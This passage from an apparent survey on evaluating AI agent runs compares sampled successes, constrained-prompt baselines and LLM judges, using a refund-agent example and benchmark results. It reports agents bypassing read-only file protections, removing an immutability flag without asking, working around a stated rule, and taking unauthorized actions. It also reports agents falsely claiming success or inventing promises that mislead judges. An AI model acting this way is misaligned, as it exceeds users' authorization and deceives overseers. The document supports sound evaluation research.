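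Repeated runs usually diverge early, so on long tasks almost every full sequence may appear only once, which pushes the estimate towards 100%. The evaluator can lower the estimate by grouping sequences that differ only in the order of independent steps. For the refund, this leaves four groups, depending on which tool the agent uses for one lookup and whether it reopens the customer's order afterwards. But the evaluator must know which steps are independent, and seeing runs succeed with two steps in either order doesn't prove that the procedure allows both.

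The estimate is rough with only 20 runs, and it applies only to further runs by the same agent under the same conditions. Another model may often take valid routes that the first one never takes, and the reference would then falsely reject many more of its runs.

### Common steps may not be necessary

Requiring only the steps that all successful runs share avoids some false rejections, but a small sample can make an optional step look necessary. If 5% of successful runs leave out an optional step, there is a 36% chance that every run in a sample of 20 includes it. Collecting more runs would eventually show that the step is optional, unless the agent always takes it, as when an agent reopens the order after every refund it pays.

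The evaluator can test a step by resetting the environment, replaying the recorded actions without it and applying the outcome check again. For a refund run that ends by reopening the order, the results would be:

| Step removed | Result of the replay | Does the task need the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Pass | Yes, to find the amount |
| Policy lookup | Pass | Yes, because the procedure requires it |
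| Payment-method lookup | Pass | Yes, to find out where to send the money |
| Refund | Fail | Yes |
| Confirmation | Fail | Yes |
| Reopening the order | Pass | No |

This replay doesn't show how the optional step differs from the three necessary lookups, because the recorded refund call already contains the right amount and account and so works without the lookups.

A better test stops the run just before the step, blocks that action and lets the agent choose all later actions. The evaluator has to repeat this several times because the agent's choices vary. An agent that can't look up the order will usually fail to refund the right amount, which shows that the order lookup is necessary. But an agent may still refund an entitled customer correctly without being able to read the policy. The test can show only which steps the outcome requires, so the evaluator must take procedural requirements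 from the written policy.

Removing one step at a time can also mislead when two steps do the same job. If the agent finds the payment method in both the order system and the customer's profile, each lookup will seem unnecessary when removed alone, even though the agent needs one of them.

### Hard tasks and one model's habits

Collecting successes is impractical when the agent rarely succeeds. If it succeeds in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) that 20 runs will all fail. An evaluator would need about 1,000 runs to get 20 successes. Xu and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since it can't give credit to failed steps when every run in a group fails.

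Excluding corrupt successes leaves even fewer tasks with a reference. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 62% of the airline tasks, but without a violation on only 22%. For GPT-5, the figures were 74% and 68%. The tasks with a reference are therefore mostly ones the agent already handles well, so an average score over them is weak evidence of how the agent performs on harder tasks.

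When successful runs are missing, a stronger model can often supply them. Zou and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each of their 1,535 tasks twice and kept 2,852 of the runs as training data. The kept runs average 52.8 turns, so this method can produce long examples. But a reference built from one model's runs also reflects that model's habits, such as which tools it uses and what extra checks it runs, so another agent could lose points for working differently.

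Using successful runs from several models reduces this problem and may also help expose faults. Cao and colleagues found that models differ in which violations they commit most often. If one model tends to skip a step and the others don't, the evaluator has a reason to check whether the step is required.

### Filtering successful runs by quality

An evaluator can also filter successful runs by the quality of their steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, score coding runs with a program that uses only the log. The score is a weighted average of seven measures. One rises if the agent works on fewer files as the run goes on, another if its actions match the intentions it has just stated, and another if it tries something different after an error. Of two passing runs on the same task, one took 36 steps and the other took 73, including many command interruptions.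 The longer run scored 0.36 lower on a scale from 0 to 1.

To test the score, Li and colleagues trained copies of the same model on different selections of 1,024 passing runs and measured how many of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified each copy solved:

| Training runs | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Lowest-scoring | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Highest-scoring | 27.6% |
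| Selected by GPT-4o | 28.4% |

The model performed worse after training on the lowest-scoring successes than it did with no additional training. It solved 14 more issues when trained on the highest-scoring runs than when trained on random ones. Li and colleagues trained only one model per selection, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

They also had five students compare pairs of successful runs on the same task. The students agreed with the score in 78.7% of 724 comparisons. This excludes another 176 comparisons in which the verdict changed when the two runs appeared in the opposite order.

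The score can remove wasteful runs, but it isn't designed to detect corrupt successes. Li and colleagues note that it doesn't check whether a passing patch fixes the underlying problem. A similar score for customer support might favour a refund run that skipped the policy lookup, because the run is short, orderly and free of errors.

Filtering also reduces the sample's coverage. If an evaluator keeps the best five of 20 successes, the chance of missing a route that 5% of successes follow rises from 36% to about 77%, even if the route has no effect on the score. Routes with a lot of exploration or recovery are even more likely to be lost. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a length limit and two minor criteria left 38,382 of 155,144 passing runs. They acknowledge that the excluded long runs may contain useful examples of recovery.

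Cao and colleagues' six conditions filter out corrupt successes better because they test whether the agent followed the policy. But the evaluator depends on a language model to recognise violations.

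## Taking runs under a constrained prompt as the reference

Another way to get a reference from the agent is to give it stricter instructions. The evaluator runs the agent on the same task with and without the added limits, and treats whatever the ordinary run did beyond the constrained one as excess or error. Suppose the prompt limits the refund agent to the three lookups, the refund and the confirmation, and it takes those five actions. Without the limits it takes eight, because it also reads the customer's two other orders and reopens the refunded order at the end. The evaluator would count those three actions as excess.

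### Scope limits, procedures and budgets

The added text can limit what the agent may touch, how it must do the task or how many steps it may take. A constrained run that succeeds and obeys the limit shows something different in each case:

| Added limit | In the refund task | What the run shows |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limit | Use only this order, the refund policy and the payment method | The agent can complete the task without going further |
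| Prescribed procedure | Look up the order, then the policy, then the payment method, then pay and confirm | The procedure works |
| Step budget | Make at most five tool calls | Five calls are enough |

A scope limit leaves the agent free to choose its route, so it's the most useful of the three for detecting overstepping.

A prescribed procedure only reproduces its author's path, so an ordinary run that does the same lookups in another order will seem to depart from it. Where the procedure gives no instruction, the run shows the agent's own habits. *TraceML* (2026) compares people with coding agents in machine-learning competitions, including an agent whose prompt prescribed a working method. The prompt changed the practices it named, but it didn't bring the agent closer to people in how often it switched between kinds of work. People switched on 13% to 14% of steps, earlier runs of the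 Codex agent on 7.1%, and the agent with the prescribed method on 2.2%.

A successful run within a step budget gives an upper limit on the number of steps the task needs. Without an exhaustive search like *DetourBench*'s, the evaluator doesn't know whether four calls would also be enough. A budget can also lead the agent to put more work into each step instead of doing less work. One prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) counts each block of code as a step and advises the agent to put several independent calls in one block. Another prompt avoids this problem by counting the calls themselves, but it warns the agent not to make a call "just in case", which would discourage the refund agent from checking that its payment went through.

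A loose budget may have no effect. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.2 with a budget of 100.

### What the comparison can and can't attribute

When an evaluator compares an agent with a person or another model, any difference may come from their tools and habits. Comparing the same agent under a constrained prompt and an ordinary one keeps the model, tools and environment the same. If the evaluator runs both prompts many times, a consistent difference must come from the prompt. A successful constrained run also shows that the agent can do the task within the limit, so if it oversteps under the ordinary prompt, the reason is not lack of ability.

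Keeping everything else the same takes care. *DetourBench* built pairs of tasks that were supposed to differ in only one respect, but an audit found that 142 pairs also differed in other ways, and *DetourBench* excluded them from the comparison.

The main objection is that the added text changes the task. An agent allowed to read only three records has a rule the ordinary agent never received. The difference between the two sets of runs measures the effect of that rule and doesn't make any step in the ordinary runs wrong. The ordinary agent may have read the other orders to see whether the shop had already refunded the purchase, a check the shop might well want.

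When the limit only restates what the request or the shop's policy already required, the evaluator can check the ordinary run against that requirement directly, and the constrained run adds only evidence that an agent can meet it. If the limit is new, an agent that never saw it can break it and still act correctly.

### Changing one part of the prompt

Qu and colleagues ran the same coding tasks with and without a block of text stating what the user had authorized. The two prompts were otherwise identical, byte for byte. On 76 tasks, the share of Claude Code runs that overstepped rose with all three models when the statement was missing:

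| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The ordinary runs contained more violations, which seems to support the method, but Qu and colleagues knew this only because they had listed the forbidden actions for each task in advance. A program checked both sets of runs against that list, so the reference was the list rather than the constrained runs. Qu and colleagues also argue that an agent whose prompt states the scope can match its actions to the text instead of inferring the boundary. Such a run therefore provides little evidence of how well the agent judges scope for itself.

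The size of the effect depends on the rest of the prompt and the choice of tasks. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 tasks by hand and regard the 17.1-point increase as an upper limit. Their main set of 500 tasks also varies the style of the request, the files and the distractions. On that set, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped on 14.4% of tasks without a statement of scope and 11.8% of tasks with an explicit one. The 2.6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

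*DetourBench*'s experiment with legal provisions, described earlier, also shows how much a small change to a prompt can alter a run. Deleting one sentence cut the success rate by 41 percentage points and added 2.9 reads of out-of-scope provisions per run. Claude Opus 4.8 used the page that the sentence pointed to in 77% of runs with the sentence and in 2% without it. However, the sentence gave information rather than setting a limit.

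An evaluator who used the runs with the sentence as the reference would count the additional reads as excess, although the agent made at least some of them because it had less information. Deleting the sentence also raised out-of-scope reads, from 0.91 to 2.72 per run, in the 176 matched pairs where both runs succeeded.

Text added to a prompt can also cause extra steps. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), coding agents given developer-written instruction files ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. GPT-5.1 mini also ran commands to find the instruction file and read it several times, even though the text was already in its context. A baseline made from such runs would contain steps that no ordinary run needs.

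Checking the result may not reveal these changes. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found that context files did not measurably improve correctness, but that one way of supplying them reduced wasteful runs of the full test suite.

### When the prompt leaves the limit unstated

Whether an action is authorized can depend entirely on the prompt. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks with and without a stated scope. In one task, the agent had an ordinary user's account on a helpdesk and had to check whether it could read a restricted ticket. The only way to read the ticket was to reassign it to that user. One prompt allowed any means of reaching the ticket, while two others prohibited changing ticket ownership. Reassigning the ticket was authorized under the first prompt and a violation under the others. An evaluator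 who used a run under either constrained prompt as the reference for the first prompt would mark a permitted action as an error.

Caldwell and colleagues also measured how much stating a scope lowered the completion rate. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 81.1% to 9.4%. They warn that such a drop could reflect restraint, confusion or ordinary failure. Many of the constrained runs that failed had also crossed the boundary. In 227 runs the agent completed the task by a forbidden action, and a language model that read the full records flagged 331 failed runs as violations too. In 46 of these failed runs, the agent found the secret code it was looking for but did not submit it. The other flags are less certain, since an expert who checked 50 flagged runs confirmed 36.

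In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 tasks in running and maintaining software, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. When the instruction named the target exactly, the agents acted in 70.9% of runs, and in 67.9% of those they did what the user intended and nothing more. When the instruction was at its vaguest, as in "the old one", the agents still acted in 59.5% of runs, but they did what the user intended and nothing more in only 8.6% of those.

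A constrained prompt that names the target gives the agent information it would otherwise have to guess or ask for. Deleting the wrong branch is still an error in this experiment, because Ji and colleagues fixed the intended branch beforehand. But the comparison wouldn't show whether the agent could have worked out which branch the user meant. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may sometimes take a defensible action other than the single one they accept.

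Real coding sessions contain similar ambiguities. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 recorded sessions midway and had a language model continue them by playing the user and writing the tool results. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got an error because the file was read-only. Depending on the model, the agent bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added a rule to the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection.

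If the runs with the rule were the reference, nearly every bypass by these two models would count as a mistake. But without the rule, as Lim and Neo point out, an agent could take the error for a broken permission that needed fixing. Some runs leave less doubt. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra found that somebody had set a flag making the file unchangeable, recognized that this had caused its first attempt to fail, and removed the flag without asking the user. An evaluator can see that mistake without comparing the run to a constrained one.

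### When the constrained run is at fault

An agent may break the limit even when the prompt states it. Kimi K3 still bypassed the file protection in 13 of Lim and Neo's 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the rule, decided it had to work around it, and tried several version-control tricks. If that run were the reference, an ordinary run that bypassed the protection would match it. In *ScopeBench*, the estimated share of constrained runs that crossed the boundary ranged from 13% to 66% across models. Ji and colleagues found that agents exceeded the authorized scope in 31.4% of runs in which they acted on an exactly named target, though some of those instructions were vague in other ways.

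Keeping only the successful constrained runs can make this worse. Caldwell and colleagues deliberately left no permitted way to finish the tasks in *ScopeBench*, so a reference built from its successful constrained runs would consist entirely of violations. Most real tasks can be done within their limits, but a limit that makes a task much harder will also make violations more common among the successes. Evaluators therefore have to check whether each constrained run obeyed the limit, as well as whether it succeeded.

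An agent may also stay within the limit because it hardly does anything, as when a refund agent stops after its first lookup. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* by Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), Llama 4 Maverick took unauthorized actions in 2.9% of runs, the lowest rate of 13 models, but it completed only 26.9% of the tasks.

Even a constrained run that succeeds and obeys the limit may leave out a useful check. With a limit of five calls, the refund agent cannot reopen the order after paying to check that the refund went through. This check looks unnecessary if the payment system works during the evaluation. But if the system occasionally fails without an error message, the ordinary agent will notice the missing refund, while the constrained agent will tell the customer that the money is on its way.

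### Separating the prompt's effect from chance

Runs differ even when the prompt stays the same, so the evaluator needs repeated runs under both the ordinary and the constrained prompt. If the agent reopens the order in half its runs under either prompt, a single pair of runs will differ on that step half the time. Suppose instead that the agent reopens the order in 12 of 20 ordinary runs and 3 of 20 constrained ones. The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18 to 72. The prompt almost certainly changed how often the agent reopens the order, but this comparison doesn't show whether reopening it is wasteful.

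To compare whole sequences, the evaluator can measure how much further apart two runs are when their prompts differ:

*E* = *d*(ordinary, constrained) − ½[*d*(ordinary, ordinary) + *d*(constrained, constrained)]

Here *d* is the average number of edits needed to turn one run into another. Suppose ordinary runs are 4 edits apart on average, constrained runs are 2 apart, and an ordinary run and a constrained run are 5 apart. The mean of 4 and 2 is 3, so *E* = 5 − 3 = 2. The evaluator can shuffle the labels "ordinary" and "constrained" among the runs many times and recalculate *E* each time. If the shuffled labels rarely produce a value as high as 2, the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

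Comparing the two kinds of run step by step doesn't work, so it's better to count something over the whole run, such as how many unrelated records the agent opened. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a web agent's first choice of action and let it continue. At each of the next three steps, the agent's action matched the one in the original run in only 22% to 28% of cases. One early difference can therefore produce many later ones, and counting each as a separate departure would exaggerate the prompt's effect.

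Chance variation can be almost as large as the effect of a prompt. On Qu and colleagues' 76 tasks, removing the statement of scope raised MiniMax-M2.7's rate of overstepping by 17.2 percentage points. But with two random seeds, its rate without the statement was 6.6% and 21.1%, a gap of 14.5 points. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes 53.9% of the variation in agents' scores to differences between repeated runs of the same setup. In 42% of the setup-task combinations it tested, the agent completed the task in some runs but not in others.

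Halving the size of the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a gain of two percentage points in the success rate takes about 9 runs per task, and a gain of one point takes about 36.

Detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs. Lim and Neo continued each session only once with the rule and once without it, but chance can't explain a fall from about 90 bypasses to none. One run per session isn't enough, though, to tell whether Kimi K3's 13 violations came from 13 situations that made a violation unusually likely or from a small chance of a violation in any session.

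Repeated runs show that the added text had an effect, but the effect may come from its length or wording rather than the limit it states. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) found a small change in a simulated financial agent's behavior after adding a legal notice that contained no instruction (p = 0.041, ten matched pairs). *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) controls for length by replacing an instruction with meaningless symbols that use the same number of tokens. It also tests guidance written for a different kind of task.

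*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests 24 paraphrases of an instruction that lets an agent make purchases, along with eight edits to details that don't affect the permission, to separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. An evaluator could do the same with a scope limit. Caldwell and colleagues tried a casual and a formal version of each limit and found almost no difference on average. For Claude Opus 4.8, however, the estimated violation rate was 11.1 points higher with the casual version. This could be chance, since there were only 30 tasks, but a baseline from one wording may not hold for another.

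### Do the departures match real errors?

The evidence for using constrained runs as a reference is indirect. The experiments above measure what a prompt changes or check runs against a list of forbidden actions. They don't test whether the steps missing from constrained runs are the ones people would call wrong.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) comes closest to this approach. It examines how far models go beyond the minimal edit when they repair a nearly correct program. Telling the models to preserve the original code brought their work closer to the minimal edit, which is an independent standard. But that standard applies to the finished code, not to the actions that produced it. The paper also notes that larger edits, such as adding defensive checks, can be reasonable in open-ended programming. Whether they are excessive depends on what the user asked for.

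In a direct test, people would mark the unnecessary and forbidden steps in ordinary runs without seeing the constrained runs. The evaluator would then count how many of the marked steps the comparison flagged and how many valid steps it flagged.

Evaluators may not need to change the prompt. Cao, Zeng and colleagues gave agents tasks with both a permitted route and a tempting unauthorized shortcut. For 86% of the tasks they analyzed, at least one run completed the task without any unauthorized action, with no limits added to the prompt. Such a run shows that an agent can fulfil the original request within its bounds. But to recognize one, the evaluator must already have a list of unauthorized actions.

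## Taking an LLM judge's verdict as the reference

An evaluator can avoid writing a reference by asking a language model whether a run was valid. This LLM judge reads the user's request, any written procedure and a record of the run, then returns a verdict. For the refund, a good judge would accept an agent that reads the policy before the order and reject one that never reads the policy, even without a list of the 36 correct sequences.

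### What the judge sees

The simplest way to use an LLM judge is to send it the whole trajectory in one request. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù and colleagues call this a direct judge. They gave it up to 300 screenshots, each shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, with the matching actions. An agentic judge gets the recording as files and uses tools to open the ones it chooses. As an agentic judge, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per recording, a tenth of the median number of steps.

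Tools can also give the judge information that the record doesn't contain. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replays the agent's actions to restore the environment's final state. The judge can then query the database or open the finished document.

Other judges label every step. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels a step +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but contributes little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error. For example, if the refund agent opens the wrong order and calculates a refund from it, both steps get −1.

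A judge can also choose the better of two runs, so that each run serves as a reference for the other. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) tests judges this way.

Finally, an evaluator can give the judge a sample solution and say that other sequences are acceptable. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-5 each task's correct solution when they had it look for corrupt successes. A sample gives the judge facts it might otherwise get wrong, such as the refund amount, without requiring a particular order of lookups. The judge may still mark runs down for harmless differences from the sample, so the evaluator should test it on valid runs that use a different sequence.

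### Why evaluators use judges

LLM judges are most attractive where a fixed check would reject valid runs. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), experts labelled 1,302 runs by web agents. The original benchmarks' rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, while a judge based on GPT-4o passed 83.1%. One rule-based check had the reference answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it.

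But the judges accepted more failed runs than the rule-based checks did. Precision is the share of passed runs that the experts also considered successful. It was 83.8% for the rule-based checks and below 70% for all 12 judges. The judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these figures are now mostly of historical interest.

The judges often relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. In one task, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. The judge didn't have the screenshot and accepted the agent's claim. A refund agent that writes "the customer is eligible" without reading the policy could mislead a judge in the same way.

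Cost is another reason to use judges. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield et al., 2026), data scientists took about 20 minutes per τ-bench run to check only the steps that judges had flagged. GPT-5.5 judged the much longer *AgentHorizon* recordings for about $0.40 each.

### Swapping the instructions

A judge that looks only for signs of completion will do well on a test in which the failed runs obviously stall or crash. Lù and colleagues designed *AgentHorizon* to avoid this. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each instruction. Each recording counts as a valid run of its own instruction and an invalid run of the other. In one invalid pairing, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, colouring it and exporting the finished design.

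After review, the benchmark has 523 valid and 850 invalid combinations. Three open-weight models each judged every combination eight times, except the combinations reserved for development. A combination went into the hard subset if at most 18 of these 24 verdicts were right. The table shows some results on the hard subset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%.

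| Judge | Set-up | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole run | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole run | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |

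GPT-5.5 with tools had the best balanced accuracy of all the judges, and it reached 92.6% on the easier subset. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, so newer models may do better.

Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Gemini rejected about a third of the valid runs, while Qwen, given the whole run, accepted more than a third of the invalid ones. An evaluator collecting training examples might prefer Gemini, because a bad example does more harm than a missing one. Qwen would be better for finding out whether an agent can do a task at all, if someone checks the runs it accepts.

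Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 7.2. The comparison doesn't show why, because the set-ups also differ in how they present the evidence. For instance, a judge with tools can open a screenshot at full size, while the direct judge might be unable to read small text in a shrunken one.

Lù and colleagues also checked that a judge needs both the instruction and the evidence. When they withheld the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called about 99% of the runs successful, whether valid or invalid. When they gave it the instruction but only the last screenshot, its balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than chance. Evidently, the final screen rarely shows whether the person met the requirement that differs.

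The judges had the most trouble identifying unwanted side effects. One recording includes a post to a company-wide Slack channel that the instruction didn't ask for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted it and GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 correctly identified only 24.1% of side effects, and Claude 12.1%.

These percentages exaggerate the problem, because they count a side effect as missed even if the judge rejected the run for another type of mistake. The hard subset has 107 side effects, and GPT-5.5 with tools wrongly accepted only about 30 invalid runs of any kind, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107, or 72%. Its verdicts are much more reliable than its reasons, which matters if the evaluator wants to know what the agent did wrong.

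The test covers only failures in which the person in the recording did a coherent task, but the wrong one. Agents also get stuck in loops, crash or gradually lose track of the request.

### How far to trust one verdict

The share of accepted runs that are valid depends on the judge's error rates and on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge has GPT-5.5's error rates from the hard subset and assesses 1,000 runs, half of them valid. It accepts 359 of the 500 valid runs and 50 of the 500 invalid ones, so 88% of the runs it accepts are valid. If only a tenth of the runs are valid, it accepts 72 valid runs and 90 invalid ones, and the share falls to 44%.

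| Valid runs among all runs | Accepted runs that are valid | Rejected runs that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 24% |
| 90% | 98% | 74% |

For a weak agent or a very hard task, more than half of the runs the judge accepts would be faulty. For an agent that is nearly always right, the judge's acceptances are reliable, but about three quarters of the runs it rejects are valid. An evaluator who treats every rejection as an agent error would then mostly be studying the judge's mistakes.

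Average success rates are easier to correct than individual verdicts. If a share *p* of the runs is valid, the judge accepts a share

*a* = 0.718*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*)

so *p* = (*a* − 0.10)/0.618. A judge that accepts 40.9% of the runs implies a true success rate of 50%.

This correction works only if the error rates are the same for every agent, and they may not be. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rate of the GPT-4o agent on WebArena tasks by 7.7 points and that of the Qwen2.5-VL agent by 19.3. As a result, it ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent, the reverse of the experts' ranking. The rule-based check underestimated both success rates and made the same ranking error.

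### High recall without detection

Evaluators often test a judge by planting faults in correct runs and measuring its recall, the share of faulty runs it flags. Mohammadi shows that recall can be high even when the judge cannot see the fault.

In the simulated support desk described earlier, Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault. Four types leave the agent's final reply unchanged:

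- looking up the order again instead of reading the policy
- requesting the policy for an invented product
- paying without checking eligibility
- refunding the wrong amount

One judge, based on Qwen2.5-14B, received only the customer's request and the final reply. For these four types, that text was the same for a faulty run as for the correct run it came from, yet the judge's recall ranged from 34% to 76%.

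The judge also flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. If the evaluator removes the eligibility check from those 17 runs, the judge gets the same 17 texts and flags the same 13. Its recall is then 76%, even though it hasn't detected any of the missing checks.

Mohammadi therefore proposes paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

In this example, Δ = 13/17 − 13/17 = 0. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged 397 of the 400 runs in the main test, which gave it a recall of 99% and a paired discrimination of about −0.01.

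The 14B model did much better when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faulty runs of the four types and none of the 100 clean runs. To find out whether the extra evidence or the instruction caused the improvement, Mohammadi varied them separately:

| What the judge saw | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply only | Δ = 0 | Δ ≈ 0 |
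| Every step | Δ = 0.69 | Δ = 1.00 |

The judge needs the agent's steps because no instruction can help it find a fault that its input doesn't show. When the judge was given the steps but told to assess only the reply, it still caught every wrong amount and every missing eligibility check. The instruction to check each step helped with the two faults involving the policy lookup. Without that instruction, the judge caught only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy.

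The judge that checked each step still missed most of the promises the agent invented in its replies. In 50 runs, the agent added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, and the judge flagged nine of these runs. Eight of the nine had the same sentence about a voucher. The judge caught only one of the 42 runs with other promises, and it accepted the agent's claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records.

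The judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but these all follow one script and vary only in whether the agent pays the refund or escalates the case. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the judge would accept a valid run with the lookups in another order.

Mohammadi also had the 14B model do 60 support tasks itself, and the results were much less clear. A program that checked the runs against the rules and the correct outcome found faults in 13. The step-checking judge flagged only six of these, along with four of the 47 runs that the program had passed. The agent had repeated a call in each of those four runs, so whether these flags were false alarms depends on whether repetition counts as a fault.

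### Labelling every step

Step labels could show whether and where a run went wrong. Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs and tested 20 language-model judges on them. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched the annotators' labels on 81.6% of steps. In 65.8% of runs, it correctly identified the first error or recognized that there was none.

The judges labelled too many steps as correct. They had most difficulty with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Whether a search was useful may depend on what the agent does with the result several steps later, so the step alone may not be enough to judge it.

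The share of correct steps is also a poor score for comparing agents. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents in the data but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. An agent that keeps trying after a mistake receives more −1 labels than one that stops.

Small per-step error rates add up over long runs. Suppose a judge labels 98% of steps correctly, far more than any judge in this test did, and its errors are independent. The chance that it labels all 55 steps of a run correctly is 0.98⁵⁵, or 33%. For a run of 121 steps, the median in *AgentHorizon*, the chance is 9%.

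The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. If it fails to notice a wrong order number at the start of a run, it will probably mislabel all the steps that depend on that number. For the same average accuracy, this clustering leaves more runs with no labeling errors than if the errors were independent, but a run that has one error may have many.

Shared errors also limit the gain from running a judge several times. Mohammadi took the majority verdict of three samples from the step-checking judge, which tripled the cost without measurable improvement. The majority verdict missed 42 of the invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three samples flagged the run.

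Pisupati and colleagues examined whether judges flag steps for the right reasons. Each judge saw only the conversation up to the step it was assessing. Annotators then read the complete run and checked the judge's explanation. Of 1,131 flagged steps:

- 49% contained an error that the judge had explained correctly
- 26% contained an error, but the explanation was wrong or inadequate
- 25% should not have been flagged

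With little reasoning, 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's flags were false alarms, compared with 16% when it reasoned at length. The annotators didn't look for errors that the judges had missed, so these figures don't measure recall.

The prompt affects what the judge flags. Pisupati and colleagues told the judges to report any inefficient or unnecessary step as an error. A judge with this prompt could flag a refund agent for reopening the order after paying the refund, even though the procedure allows it. An evaluator who wants to know about both inefficient or unnecessary steps and broken rules should ask the judge to report them separately.

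### Long runs and judges' biases

Wang and colleagues compared judges on 1,171 pairs of tool-using runs, each with a preferred run and a similar but worse one. Qwen-Plus had the best average accuracy, 69.96%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. GPT-5 chose correctly in 84.8% of the pairs about refusing unsafe requests but in only 45.8% of those from the hardest planning tasks, so a judge's average can hide large weaknesses.

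Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell most steeply for judges that compared two runs, possibly because they had to read both at once. The result for the longest inputs probably comes from few examples, since no single run in the benchmark was longer than 30,000 tokens. The median run had only nine turns.

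The judges' wrong choices show several biases that could distort a reference:

- They preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly.
- They rewarded an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated exactly the call that had failed.
- When the user changed a request midway, weaker judges gave credit for completing the original one.
- They sometimes overlooked a safety violation at the end of a run if the earlier steps had gone well.

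A judge with the first of these biases would favour a refund agent that opened all the customer's other orders, whereas an evaluator looking for waste or overstepping would want that agent marked down. A judge with the third would pass an agent that refunds a card after the customer has asked for store credit.

Judges may also prefer whichever run comes first. Wang and colleagues controlled for this by presenting every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

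*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a direct test of whether a judge prefers longer runs. A program pads a reference trajectory with redundant repeated steps, and the evaluator counts how often the judge prefers the padded version. The paper reports results only for text, not for agent trajectories. In the text comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi.

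### Judges that can check the environment

A judge that can check the environment depends less on the agent's account. Shi and colleagues tested the same models as judges with and without tools on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 59.0% to 72.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5% to 77.3%.

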